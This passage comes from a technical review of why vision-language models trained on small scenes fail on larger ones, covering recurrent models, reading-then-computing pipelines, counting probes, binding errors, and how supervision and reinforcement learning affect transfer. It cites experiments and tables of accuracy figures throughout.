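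After training on games with up to 30 swaps, the recurrent model got 99% right on games with 50, compared with 38% for the same VLM fine-tuned without recurrence. Guessing gives 33%. The non-recurrent model was already near chance at 30 swaps, so extrapolation alone does not explain its failure at 50. A second experiment, with more training data on this kind of game, is more convincing because both models scored at least 90% on games of up to 30 swaps, with one to three balls and three or five cups. At 50 swaps, the non-recurrent model fell to between 20% and 44%, while the recurrent one stayed between 87% and 100%.

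Ye and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the output of each layer in both networks to find where the ball's position could be read. In the ordinary model, the position first became readable about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps. The model has eight attention layers, and after about ten swaps the position was no longer readable in any layer. In the recurrent model, it was readable after the fourth attention layer at each of 100 swaps. This is direct evidence that a VLM that answers in one pass can run out of layers.

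So small crops are not required, although the video partly serves the same purpose. Each group of frames shows at most a small part of the game, and the swaps appear in the order they happen. In a still picture of 20 switches, the order has to come from choosing where to look.

Lotfi and colleagues come closer to a true counterexample, because their model receives a whole still image at every step. It redraws the image with a little more of the solution marked, for instance by colouring the next stretch of a maze, and uses only the new image for the next step. They trained it on mazes where the start and the goal, if connected, were at most 30 steps apart. On the harder mazes it got 99.8% right, while a model that drew the complete solution at once got 54.4%. They also tested a parity task on rows of photographs, with two to four photographs per row in training and five in the test. The step-by-step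 model scored 82.2% and the other 48.6%.

*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) found that its networks worked because they received the whole problem again at each step. They computed running sums on 512-bit strings with up to 97.12% accuracy, but could solve only a handful of these strings when they didn't receive the input again.

Like the glimpse model, these successful models make a small change at each step, and that change looks similar in short and long problems. Taking small glimpses is one way to achieve this. Another is drawing progress onto the picture, but Lotfi and colleagues had to supply the intermediate drawings for training.

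### Whether recurrence is necessary, and whether it is enough

The claim about recurrence holds up better if recurrence means repeating the same update, whatever the architecture. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) ran the same transformer block as many times as the problem required, which greatly improved results on longer inputs for tasks such as parity. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studied the internals of small looped models that follow chains of relations in a knowledge graph. A mechanism for picking the next relation kept working beyond the maximum training length of 12. However, the number of repetitions has to grow with the problem. When Ye and colleagues ran their VLM twice, it scored 42% on 50 swaps.

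Written reasoning can also supply the repetition, since each new word can build on the last result, but the model may still fail to carry a long computation through. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer to write successive states while hiding all but the latest one. On parity, it generalized from 30 bits in training to between 50 and 55. Among current models without fine-tuning, GPT-6 Sol solved 97% of the 50-swap shell games when it could reason first and 35% when it had to answer directly. Claude Opus 5.5, also with reasoning, solved 97.6% of games with ten swaps but only 40% of those with 50.

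Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, explain why recurrence helps. A recurrent network can't go back to earlier inputs, so it has to fold each one into its state as it arrives. They call this preference for step-by-step updates an induction bias, after the step in a mathematical proof that leads from one case to the next. It should let a network apply what it learns from short sequences to long ones, and they measure this with a sharing factor:

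κ = (examples needed by separate models, one per length, added together) / (examples needed by one model for all lengths)

If κ is well above 1, training on one length helps with the others. For addition modulo 5 on sequences of 2 to 10 numbers, transformers that wrote out their steps had a κ of 0.28, which means one model for all nine lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as nine separate models combined. Recurrent networks had a κ well above 1 in the training formats that suited them, which were also the formats in which they generalised to longer sequences.

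Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the format strongly affected how well LSTMs handled longer sequences. They tested networks on sequences twice as long as any in training, with accuracy rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. LSTMs scored 1.00 on parity when training gave them the correct running result at each digit, but close to 0 in most cases when they had to read the whole sequence before writing out all the running results. Transformers stayed near 0 in every format.

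The glimpse model's success in the switch experiments may be due partly to its training rather than its architecture. It learned by imitating an expert program that always chose the right place to look next, and at each step it was also told whether the switch in view was pressed. Such guidance is easy to generate for switches and arrows, but Madan and colleagues acknowledge that learning where to look in general is an open problem. The recurrent VLM needed similar help. Ye and colleagues found that it stayed at chance even on short games without labels for the ball's position after each group of frames. On ordinary videos, it was 7.7 points worse than the unmodified VLM at recalling the order of events.

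Recurrent networks can also fail when all their training sequences have the same length. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained LSTMs on parity with only the final answer as a label. LSTMs trained on a mixture of lengths from two to five scored 1.00 on sequences of ten. The score was 0.09 when every training sequence had five digits, 1.00 when every one had ten, and 0 when every one had 30. The XOR images that Chen and colleagues used for fine-tuning all had three digits and gave only the final answer, so replacing the VLM with a recurrent one might not have been enough to get from three digits to five.

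## Does the model fail to see the objects or to apply the rule?

The explanations so far concern what a model does with the objects in an image. But a model can also answer wrongly because it misreads a digit or overlooks a shape, and a larger scene gives it more chances to do either. To separate errors in seeing the objects from errors in applying the rule, an experiment has to hold one of the two steps fixed, for instance by having an exact program apply the rule to whatever the model reads.

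### Reading first, then computing

Chen and colleagues built such a system, VLC, in which the VLM only reports what the image shows. The prompt contains five worked examples and a question such as "What are the two numbers?" Ordinary code extracts the numbers from the reply and writes them in binary. A Boolean circuit, a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT operations, then computes the final answer. A compiler builds the circuit from the written rule before the test, and the circuit is not trained.

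In one of their examples, the VLM replies "640, 280". With ten bits each, these numbers are

640 = 1010000000

280 = 0100011000

The circuit works from right to left, using the formulas for xᵢ, sᵢ and cᵢ₊₁ given earlier. At the first three positions, both bits are 0, so it writes 0. At the fourth, only the second number has a 1, so it writes 1. No position has a 1 in both numbers, so there are no carries, and the output is 1110011000, or 920. Adding 3 (11) and 1 (01) requires carries. Both right-hand bits are 1, so the circuit writes 0 and carries 1. At the next position, it adds the carry to a single 1, writes 0 and carries 1 again, which gives 100, or 4.

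If the VLM had read 640 as 840, the circuit would have returned 1120, which is the correct sum of the numbers it received. Every error in this system is therefore a reading error, except for replies that the code can't parse.

The table gives results for the VLM without fine-tuning. "Whole list correct" is the concept accuracy, the share of images in which the VLM identified every object correctly. The last column gives Prism's scores, where a language model rather than the circuit applies the rule.

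| Task and size | Whole list correct | Circuit applies the rule | Language model applies the rule (Prism) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 3 | 54.49 | 54.62 | 50.22 |
| Addition, 5 | 57.76 | 57.79 | 46.21 |
| Addition, 7 | 52.06 | 52.06 | 30.69 |
| XOR, 3 | 97.10 | 97.37 | 51.06 |
| XOR, 5 | 64.50 | 72.78 | 50.19 |
| XOR, 7 | 48.76 | 60.31 | 50.53 |
| Shape and colour, 3 | 91.49 | 95.97 | 58.30 |
| Shape and colour, 5 | 72.97 | 89.97 | 55.06 |
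| Shape and colour, 7 | 62.43 | 92.21 | 56.35 |

On addition, the circuit is right almost exactly as often as the VLM reads both numbers correctly. When the same VLM was asked for the sum directly, also after five worked examples, it solved only 6.95% of the five-digit problems, although it could read both numbers in 57.76% of them. Only the question differed between the two tests, so most of the model's errors on addition must arise after reading. On longer XOR rows, the VLM fails both to read the digits and to apply the rule. It read fewer than half of the seven-digit rows correctly, and its direct answers were at chance.

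### When a language model or a program applies the rule

Misreading can't explain Prism's chance-level score on three-digit XOR, because the VLM read 97% of those rows correctly. The prompt required the language model to output True or False without an explanation, so it couldn't work through the digits in writing. Chen and colleagues also tried larger language models. Adding 29 billion parameters improved accuracy on five-digit XOR by only 2%, but larger models helped on the other two tasks.

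Prism's language model can clearly do some addition, but its accuracy falls gradually as the numbers get longer. Assuming every misread problem led to a wrong sum, it solved 92% of the correctly read three-digit problems, 80% of the five-digit ones and 59% of the seven-digit ones. Reading accuracy hardly changed across the three sizes, so this decline is in computation alone.

In ViperGPT, GPT-4o writes a short program for the task, and the program calls a detection model to find the objects and the VLM to identify each one.

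| ViperGPT's accuracy | Size 3 | Size 5 | Size 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 19.71 | 1.92 | 0.04 |
| XOR | 85.66 | 45.36 | 42.74 |
| Shape and colour | 96.56 | 91.18 | 84.70 |

Chen and colleagues checked GPT-4o's programs for three objects and found them correct. The failure on addition begins with the detection model, which could not pick out the digits in two rows of handwriting. It did find the separate shapes and the digits in a single row, and ViperGPT did well on those tasks at size three.

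The XOR scores on longer rows may be due to the program rather than to detection errors. The published program combines the first, second and third digits by position, so on a row of five it would leave out the last two and score about 50%. The program for shapes loops over every object it finds, so it works for any number of them, and ViperGPT kept most of its accuracy on that task. If Chen and colleagues reused the three-digit program on longer rows, then ViperGPT failed on them for the same reason a model with a three-digit shortcut would. If GPT-4o wrote a new program for each length, detection errors are the more likely cause.

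Generated code can also contain the wrong rule. When Chen and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller CodeLlama-13B, CodeLlama's addition program summed the individual digits, so 640 + 280 would give 20, and accuracy fell to almost zero.

### Fine-tuning only the reading

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the VLM on three-object images again, with target text that listed the objects instead of giving the answer. They put the fine-tuned model back into VLC and left the circuit unchanged.

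| Task | Measure | Size 3 | Size 5 | Size 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | whole list correct | 99.80 | 88.39 | 74.90 |
| XOR | answer correct | 99.80 | 90.54 | 83.77 |
| Addition | whole list correct | 86.46 | 68.32 | 53.07 |
| Addition | answer correct | 86.46 | 68.32 | 53.07 |
| Shape and colour | whole list correct | 99.97 | 96.50 | 85.75 |
| Shape and colour | answer correct | 100.00 | 99.22 | 97.37 |

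Training on three objects improved reading accuracy at all three sizes on all three tasks, though only by one point on seven-digit addition. Reading accuracy still fell as scenes grew, but far too slowly to explain the end-to-end accuracy, which was at chance on five-digit XOR and 2.53% on five-digit addition.

Reading accuracy falls partly because longer problems have more digits to get right. On addition, 86.46% accuracy on six digits corresponds to 97.6% per digit if errors are independent. At that rate, the model would read all ten digits of a five-digit problem correctly 78% of the time and all fourteen digits of a seven-digit problem 71% of the time. The actual figures are 68% and 53%, so accuracy per digit also falls, to about 96%.

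On XOR, the answer is right more often than the list because misread digits can cancel out. Each misread digit changes the number of ones by one, up or down, and so flips the result between 0 and 1. Two flips restore it:

XOR of the digits as read = true XOR ⊕ (1 if an odd number of digits is wrong, otherwise 0)

The row "10110" has three ones, so its XOR is 1. If the model misreads it as "10111", there are four ones and the answer becomes 0. If the model misreads it as "10101", two digits are wrong, but there are still three ones, so the answer is 1. The fine-tuned system misread about 25% of the seven-digit rows and still gave the correct XOR for more than a third of those.

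That is more cancellation than independent errors would produce. If each digit had the same chance of being wrong, a reading accuracy of 74.90% on seven digits would give about 78% correct answers, not 83.77%. The errors must therefore tend to come in pairs. Swapping two neighbouring digits, as in reading "10" as "01", would produce such a pair. Errors are much less likely to cancel in sums. Before fine-tuning, the circuit got only about four more of the 3,000 three-digit sums right than the VLM had read correctly.

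The shape-and-colour results also give indirect evidence about the unknown mix of labels in the test images. If the generator drew seven-shape scenes at random, about 1.1% would be True. Random misreadings would turn each scene into another random one, with the same 1.1% chance of being True, so the circuit could be wrong on at most about 2.2% of misread images. It was wrong on about 18% of them (2.63% of all images were wrong and 14.25% were misread), which suggests that the test set contains many more True scenes than random draws would give. InternVL3.5's 97.67% accuracy on seven shapes would then reflect real transfer of the rule rather than a tendency to answer False. However, systematic misreadings, or lists with a shape missing, could also cause errors at this rate.

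The addition results weaken the explanation that the end-to-end model collapsed because training on short answers taught it to stop writing too early. After recognition training on only three-digit numbers, the model wrote two five-digit numbers correctly for 68.32% of images. The comparison isn't quite fair, since VLC's prompt includes worked examples and the end-to-end model had none.

### What the circuit can't show

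Unlike a model fine-tuned end to end, VLC doesn't have to learn the rule, because Chen and colleagues wrote it into the circuit. Their circuit for three-digit addition takes ten bits per number, but five-digit numbers need 17 bits and seven-digit numbers need 24, so they also had to supply a larger circuit for each size. VLC's accuracy on large scenes is therefore no evidence that any model can learn addition or XOR from small ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs rules in symbolic form and a new circuit for each task.

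The circuit is better understood as a way to measure how many answers would be right if the second step never failed. Even for this purpose, the recognition-tuned model is an imperfect stand-in for the end-to-end one, because the two have different weights. Fine-tuning on final answers may have damaged the end-to-end model's ability to read long rows. The end-to-end model also received less supervision, with one bit for each three-digit XOR image instead of three.

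One could settle this by asking the end-to-end model to list the digits in the images it gets wrong, but the paper reports reading accuracy only for VLC and Prism. So far, the only comparison of reading and answering with the same weights is for the model without fine-tuning, which showed a very large gap between the two on addition.

### Counting stones beyond the training range

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked inside a network for the point of failure. They trained a tiny VLM from scratch to count the black stones on a 19 by 19 Go board. Its image encoder and language model have two layers each, and every vector has 32 numbers. The boards also contain white stones, and the numbers of black and white stones differ by up to 30, so the model can't estimate the count from how full the board is.

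The language model first learned to count how often a character occurs in a text, up to 99 times. The full model then learned to count 0 to 49 stones on a board, while the text training continued. By the end, it could write every number up to 99, but it had never been trained to give a number above 49 for an image.

The model was right on every new board with up to 49 stones and on none with 50 or more. It still counted characters perfectly up to 99, but failed at 100 and above. Pang and colleagues say the model can count but cannot apply that ability to images. The failure at 100 suggests that its ability to count is itself limited, since a model with a general counting procedure should not fail exactly where its text training ended.

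To find out whether the stones still registered, Pang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the vectors inside a network. For the vector zᵢ of each of the 361 board positions, the probe f outputs 1 if there is a black stone and 0 if not. Adding up the outputs gives a count:

N = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁)

The probe was trained only on boards with up to 49 stones, but its count was correct on boards with up to 120. The encoder therefore kept the information needed for the right answer, and the failure occurs in a later step.

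The probe doesn't show Pang and colleagues' stronger claim, that the encoder represents quantity correctly beyond the training range, because it detects one stone at a time and the experimenters add up the results. The set-up also makes detection easy. Each stone fills exactly one of the encoder's patches, so the vector for a patch should change little when there are more stones elsewhere.

A second test is better evidence that the network combines the stones into something like a quantity. The model saw a board and a list of characters and had to say whether the number of stones equaled the number of characters. In training, the boards for this task again had at most 49 stones. With 50 to 99 stones, the model was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though it could not name any of these numbers. But a rough estimate is enough if the two quantities differ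 sufficiently, so 70% accuracy doesn't require an exact count.

Neither test shows whether the model uses the information that the probe found. To check this, Pang and colleagues hid the vectors of k black stones from the model's attention layers. If the model relies on those vectors, its count should drop by exactly k. This happened almost every time for up to three stones and somewhat less reliably for four. For five, the paper gives two different rates, 77.2% and 73.25%. They ran this test only on boards with 0 to 49 stones, where the model counts correctly, so it shows how the model gets its right answers but not what goes wrong at 50.

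When shown more than 49 stones, the model mostly answered 49, gave a small number such as 5 or 6, or wrote nothing. If it had been counting with occasional mistakes, its answers would have been close to the true number. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model never learned to turn large visual quantities into number words. They call this the fractured magnitude hypothesis, because the model seems to handle quantities in images and in text separately. As evidence, they report that the attention heads needed for counting stones and those needed for counting characters did not overlap in 73.58% of cases.

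Transformers that compute XOR from the total number of ones fail in a similar way on totals that were rare in training. In both cases, the network detects the objects and may even combine them correctly, but the last step of the rule it learned works only within the range it was trained on.

### The same tests on a large model

Pang and colleagues repeated parts of the study on Qwen3-VL-32B, a model they did not train. They used smaller boards, 6 by 6, with 0 to 20 black stones, and let the model reason in writing before answering. Its accuracy at counting the stones fell quickly above five and was close to zero by 15, while it counted characters in text much better. A probe on the image encoder recovered the true number of stones with an average error below 0.1. In the language model, probes stayed above 99% accuracy through the first 40 of the 63 layers tested and declined slightly after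 that.

Qwen3-VL-32B's errors followed a different pattern from the small model's. Its answers on images were spread widely around the true number, as if it were estimating, whereas its wrong answers on text were usually off by one. So the large model also fails to use information that it has, but it shows no sign of the sharp break that the small model showed at its training limit.

This part of the study tests counting. It could hardly test transfer from small scenes to larger ones, because nobody outside the developer knows which quantities Qwen3-VL saw in training. It covers only one model because the other open models that Pang and colleagues tried could not count even ten stones well enough to be worth testing.

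The small model can be tested for transfer, but it leaves out much of what makes real images difficult, because its stones are identical, never overlap and line up with the patches. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that hidden or varied objects in natural images may cause perception errors that their boards exclude. Their results show that good perception is not enough for counting objects in larger scenes, but not that perception is good in general.

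### When objects interfere with one another

Psychologists have long studied how people match features to the right objects, a question they call the binding problem. Someone who glances at a green square and a red circle may report a red square. Given more time, people avoid such errors by attending to one object at a time.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 make similar errors. Stronger models have long since replaced all four, but the experiments separate the number of objects from the difficulty of telling them apart.

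In one task, the models had to decide whether a green circle was present among up to 50 red ones, and they were always right. In another, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to identify it. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. Neither task requires a long computation, and both used similar numbers of objects, so the difference in accuracy must come from how the models see them.

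Campbell and colleagues then asked the models to describe scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes and measured the risk of confusion by counting feature triplets. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixes up the features might report a yellow X. The models made more errors on scenes with more triplets.

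This is a reason to expect the model's reading of a scene to get worse faster than the number of objects grows, because the number of sets of three grows faster too. Three objects form one such set, five form 10 and seven form 35. The shape-and-colour task has only three shapes and three colours, so a large share of these sets are feature triplets.

The models also counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all were identical. Chen and colleagues' results may show the same effect. Before fine-tuning, their VLM correctly read all seven digits of a binary row in 48.76% of images, but all fourteen digits of two seven-digit decimal numbers in 52.06%. Binary rows contain many repeated digits, which may make it easy to lose or add one. Alternatively, the VLM may have had more practice with decimal numbers.

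The most direct test of perception in this study kept the reasoning the same and reduced the number of objects per image. The models had to choose which of two pairs of shapes matched a third pair in how the two shapes were related, for example having the same shape but different colours. Campbell and colleagues either showed all six objects in one image or put each pair in its own image.

| GPT-4v's accuracy (%) | One image | Three images |
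|---|---|---|
| Finding the matching pair | 91 | 99 |
| Naming the relations | 80 | 91 |
| Naming all the features | 85 | 100 |

Splitting the image helped GPT-4v on every part of the task, so some of its apparent reasoning errors were errors of perception. But perception errors don't explain every failure. Gemini Ultra 1.5 could name all the features whether it was given one image or three, but it found the matching pair only 56% of the time with one image and 60% with three.

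Campbell and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on scenes with many objects would not be a good solution. Confusion arises because a model uses the same code for "red" whatever the object is, but this shared code also lets it recognise new combinations. If fine-tuning removed the confusion by giving each combination its own code, the model would lose that ability.

The recognition results for VLC seem to contradict this argument but don't rule it out. Fine-tuning on three shapes raised reading accuracy on five shapes from 72.97% to 96.50% and on seven from 62.43% to 85.75%. But the training images contained all nine combinations of shape and colour, so separate codes for the nine kinds of object would have worked just as well. Testing the argument would require leaving out, say, every blue square during training and including some in the test.

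### More items of the same kind

The number of objects is only one measure of a scene's difficulty. In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) separate the effects of objects, attributes such as "dark brown", and relations such as "in". They tested models that score how well a caption fits an image. Each model had to pick the correct caption over four others, each with one item changed, such as "chair" instead of "sofa".

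They then fitted a linear formula to the accuracy for each kind of change:

accuracy = β_O × objects + β_A × attributes + β_R × relations + constant

The numbers of objects, attributes and relations are those mentioned in the caption. A negative β means each additional item of that kind lowers accuracy. The results for OpenCLIP, a widely used open model, were as follows, in percentage points.

| Changed item | Per extra object | Per extra attribute | Per extra relation |
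|---|---|---|---|
| Object | −2.50 | +1.21 | +2.32 |
| Attribute | +1.76 | −3.32 | −1.84 |
| Relation | +0.60 | +1.17 | −2.86 |

Models usually lose the most accuracy when a caption gains more items of the kind being tested, such as more objects when the model has to spot a wrong object. Gandhi and colleagues call this effect self-load and found it in nearly every model and type of caption they tried. Adding items of other kinds helped more often than it hurt, probably because they provide context. There are exceptions, such as Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, where an extra relation lowered accuracy on attributes by 3.71 points, more than an extra attribute did (3.17).

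Many of the additional items raised accuracy, so caption length alone doesn't explain the effect. Changing one word does alter a long caption less than a short one, but if that were the only cause, every additional item should lower accuracy.

They also measured how much of the difficulty comes from having to check everything at once. They broke each caption into short ones with a single item each, such as "There is a sofa in the image", and counted a success only if the model got every short caption right. With objects, attributes and relations combined, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B did 5.34 points better on the short captions, and OpenCLIP did 0.83 points better. Having to check the items together therefore explains only part of the difficulty.

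A row of digits is an extreme case of adding more items of the same kind, so if self-load applies, models should read longer rows less accurately. This prediction is only weakly supported, because Gandhi and colleagues varied how much the caption mentions, not how many things the image contains, and their models rank captions instead of writing answers. Their study also leaves open whether the loss arises when the model encodes the image or when it matches the image with the text.

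### Current models on crowded scenes

A year ago, even simple drawings were hard for many VLMs. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to count up to 20 triangles, squares or circles. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 58% of the counts right when an image contained one kind of shape, 54% with two kinds and 30% with three. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to mixing shapes. But each kind could occur up to 20 times, so images with three kinds also contained about three times as many objects as images with one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of mixing shapes from the effect of adding objects.

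The strongest models can now sometimes read much larger drawings without error. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to list every shape in 50 dense drawings and state how many of each kind there were. In one drawing with 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed 173 objects, each matching a different shape of the right kind, but the counts it stated in the same response added up to 188.

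This was typical. GPT-6.1 wrote a perfect list for 20 of the 50 drawings but then stated wrong counts for 19 of those 20. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a perfect list for 39 and stated wrong counts for all 39. When Shi and colleagues had a program count the list entries instead, the error per kind of shape fell by 71% to 84%. The program plays the same role as the circuit in VLC, and the result is similar. On clean drawings, much of the error arises after the model has read the scene.

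In photographs such as aerial images, where the lists missed objects, counting the entries made little difference for these two models. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between drawings and photographs in nine other models. For each model, it measured the largest number of black dots up to which the model gave the exact count at least 80% of the time. This limit was 3 for Grok 4.20, 7 for Qwen3-VL-32B, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On photographs with 8 to 80 objects, the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was exactly right only 52% of the time. With 61 to 80 objects, the strongest models were right only about 20% of the time.

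To find out why the models miscounted, Jia and colleagues had them place a numbered tag on each object. In the photographs, Gemini 3.1 Pro left 28.7% of the objects untagged but tagged only 1.8% twice. Some objects may have been wrongly scored as untagged, because a tag on a long object can lie too far from the centre that human annotators marked. Still, a model that overlooks a quarter of the objects can't count them correctly by any rule, so perception limits performance on crowded photographs.

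Seeing every object may not be enough either, if the model can't tell when two of them are the same object. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv et al., 2026) tested 40 models on photographs with mirrors and glass. In one example, five cats are visible, but one is a reflection of another, so there are only four. The models had to count what is visible, count the actual objects, and answer questions about how the two are related. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question about a scene correctly in 13.36% of cases, compared with 3.38% for GPT-6 Astra and an average of 95.98% for people.

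The measure is strict because each scene has about seven questions. A model with 75% accuracy on each question, and independent errors, would also get all seven right only 13% of the time. But the separate scores support the same conclusion. Gemini 3.7 Flash had an average relative error of 20% when counting everything visible and 34% on questions that depend on matching objects with their reflections. Higher image resolution brought only limited gains in the share of scenes with every answer right. Asking the related questions together raised that share considerably, although the models saw the same images.

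## How the training signal changes what carries over to larger scenes

When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM to list the objects in three-object images instead of giving the answer, it also got better at reading scenes with five and seven objects. So a skill learned on small scenes can carry over to larger ones. But listing digits is easier to extend than computing their XOR, and the comparison doesn't show whether a richer training signal could have taught the model the rule itself.

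Researchers have several alternatives to training a model on answers alone. They can include written steps in the target text, have the model first write out the image as text, or use a program to reward the model's own correct answers.

### Reading longer paths through a table

In *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning*, Park, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) kept the rule fixed and varied the training signal. In their simplest task, the model must read out every digit between a start cell and an end cell in a table, row by row. Training paths have 5 to 10 cells, and the hardest test paths have 25 to 30. Every table exists both as an image and as LaTeX code, the plain text that a typesetting program turns into the table.

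The main model joined two image encoders to an eight-billion-parameter language model. It got 80% of the long text paths right after training on 80,000 short text paths, but only 20% of the long image paths right after training on short image paths. Both training sets included written steps that named each cell's row and column, so written steps alone did not make the skill carry over to longer paths in images.

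The scoring makes this gap look larger than the difference in accuracy per cell, because a path counts as correct only if every digit is right. If errors were independent, 80% on paths of 25 to 30 cells would mean about 99.2% accuracy per cell, and 20% would mean about 94.3%. Accuracy after image training also depended on the highlight colour, ranging from 30% to 70% on paths of 15 to 20 cells. Park and colleagues scored the digits in the written steps rather than in the final answer, because only the steps showed the transfer to longer paths.

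They then compared five kinds of supervision, all restricted to short paths.

| Supervision | What the model receives | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Text | LaTeX code | steps and answer |
| Image | picture | steps and answer |
| Image-via-Text | picture | LaTeX code, then steps and answer |
| Text+Image | equal mix of Text and Image examples | steps and answer |
| Mix | equal mix of Text, Image and Image-via-Text examples | as in each kind |

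Image-via-Text did much better than Text+Image on long image paths, even though Park and colleagues used the same number of different tables for both. Training on the two formats side by side was evidently not enough for the model to apply its skill with text to images. Writing out the table first turns the image into a text problem, which the model can already solve at greater lengths. The model writes the table by copying one cell after another, so a larger table only requires more copying.

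However, the outputs become three times as long. A model trained on Mix avoids most of this extra length because it usually goes straight from the picture to the steps, yet it keeps most of the accuracy of Image-via-Text. On paths of 15 to 20 cells, it almost matched the model trained and tested on text, though a gap remained at 25 to 30. Park and colleagues describe the conversion as internalised, meaning that the model still benefits from having learned to write out the table, even when it doesn't write one.

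However, when they removed the steps from the training text, all at once or gradually, the skill no longer carried over to hard images. They repeated some of the experiments with two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, including the seven-billion-parameter version that Chen and colleagues used, and got consistent results.

### Learning the hard part from text

Text training worked so well on this task that the model only had to connect pictures to a skill it could already extend. Park and colleagues also built three tasks without that advantage:

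- In Table Readout, the model follows a winding path through a table. Simple paths average 12 cells and have up to four straight segments, while hard paths average 35 cells and have more than four.
- In Grid Navigation, it must collect objects and avoid obstacles. Simple grids have one or two objects and one kind of obstacle, and hard grids have two to five objects and three to five kinds of obstacle.
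- In Visual Analogy, it picks one of four pictures to complete a pattern. Hard puzzles use combinations of attribute and relation that never occur in training, but they are not larger.

Models trained only on simple examples never scored above 25% on hard ones, in text or in images, whatever the kind of supervision. The next step added hard examples as half of the training data, but only in text, so the model still saw no hard images in training.

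| Accuracy on hard images (%) | Simple examples only | Hard text added | Hard text added after an alignment phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table Readout | at most 25 | 64 | 76 |
| Grid Navigation | at most 25 | 92 | 96 |
| Visual Analogy | at most 25 | 35 | 56 |

The alignment phase is a short first round of training on 10,000 simple examples, half in text and half with the image written out as text. The 35% score on Visual Analogy is a small gain over the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

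These are large improvements, but the model learned the hard cases from text and applied them to pictures, rather than generalizing from the simple cases. Chen and colleagues' test on five-digit rows was more demanding.

Park and colleagues also used hard images from Table Readout to measure where the simple examples fell short. The model trained only on simple examples transcribed the hard tables as well as the model that had also trained on hard text. But it was much worse at producing the solution when given the image and a correct written copy of the table. Adding hard text partway through training sharply reduced the loss on the solution but barely changed the loss on copying. This agrees with the results of pairing a VLM with a fixed circuit, where reading extended to larger scenes much better than the rule did.

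To see why hard text helped with hard images, they compared gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the parameters. Let g_S be the average gradient of the loss on simple images and g_H the average gradient on hard images. A small training step of size η on simple images lowers the loss on hard images by about η⟨g_S, g_H⟩, where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. A step of the same size on the hard images themselves would lower it by about η⟨g_H, g_H⟩. The alignment score is the ratio of the two:

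⟨g_S, g_H⟩ / ⟨g_H, g_H⟩

A score of 1 means a training step on simple images helps as much as a step on hard ones, and a score of 0 means it doesn't help at all. Adding hard text raised the score, so how much simple images helped depended on what else the model was learning at the time. Computing the score requires hard images, so researchers can use it to explain a success but not to replace a test on large scenes.

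The content of the written steps mattered as much as their presence. In an early version of Grid Navigation, the steps gave only the current cell and the next move, such as "(2, 2): backtrack". A model trained on images with these steps learned the format and headed towards the goal, but it ignored the obstacles, since nothing in the text explained why a path had to turn back. Park and colleagues then rewrote the steps to list every possible move and explain each rejection. Performance on harder grids became almost perfect in both text and images, whichever kind of supervision they used. They dropped this version because it no longer showed differences between the methods, but it is a clear case where training on small scenes did carry over.

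One reason may be that the longer steps break the problem into checks that look the same in any grid, such as whether the cell to the right has an obstacle. Steps that leave out part of the work may not help. For example, the VLM that Madan and colleagues fine-tuned to follow switches wrote down where to look but still failed on longer paths.

### Imitation and reward

All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate supplied text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely.

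One common method has the model answer the same question several times and compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes all the text in the two correct answers more likely, including any reasoning, however it is worded.

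Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for training with reward in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on a card game and on street navigation. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in one test. In navigation, the model learned to answer with compass directions and was then tested on using words such as "left" and "slightly right". Two further tests kept the rules and changed only the appearance, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities.

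| Test (% correct) | Before either method | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction words, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse than the starting point on every test, while reinforcement learning made it better. Reinforcement learning also improved the model's recognition of the cards, whereas further supervised fine-tuning worsened it. Chu and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning may have fitted the few tokens that name the cards less well because it was fitting the reasoning text, which makes up more of the target.

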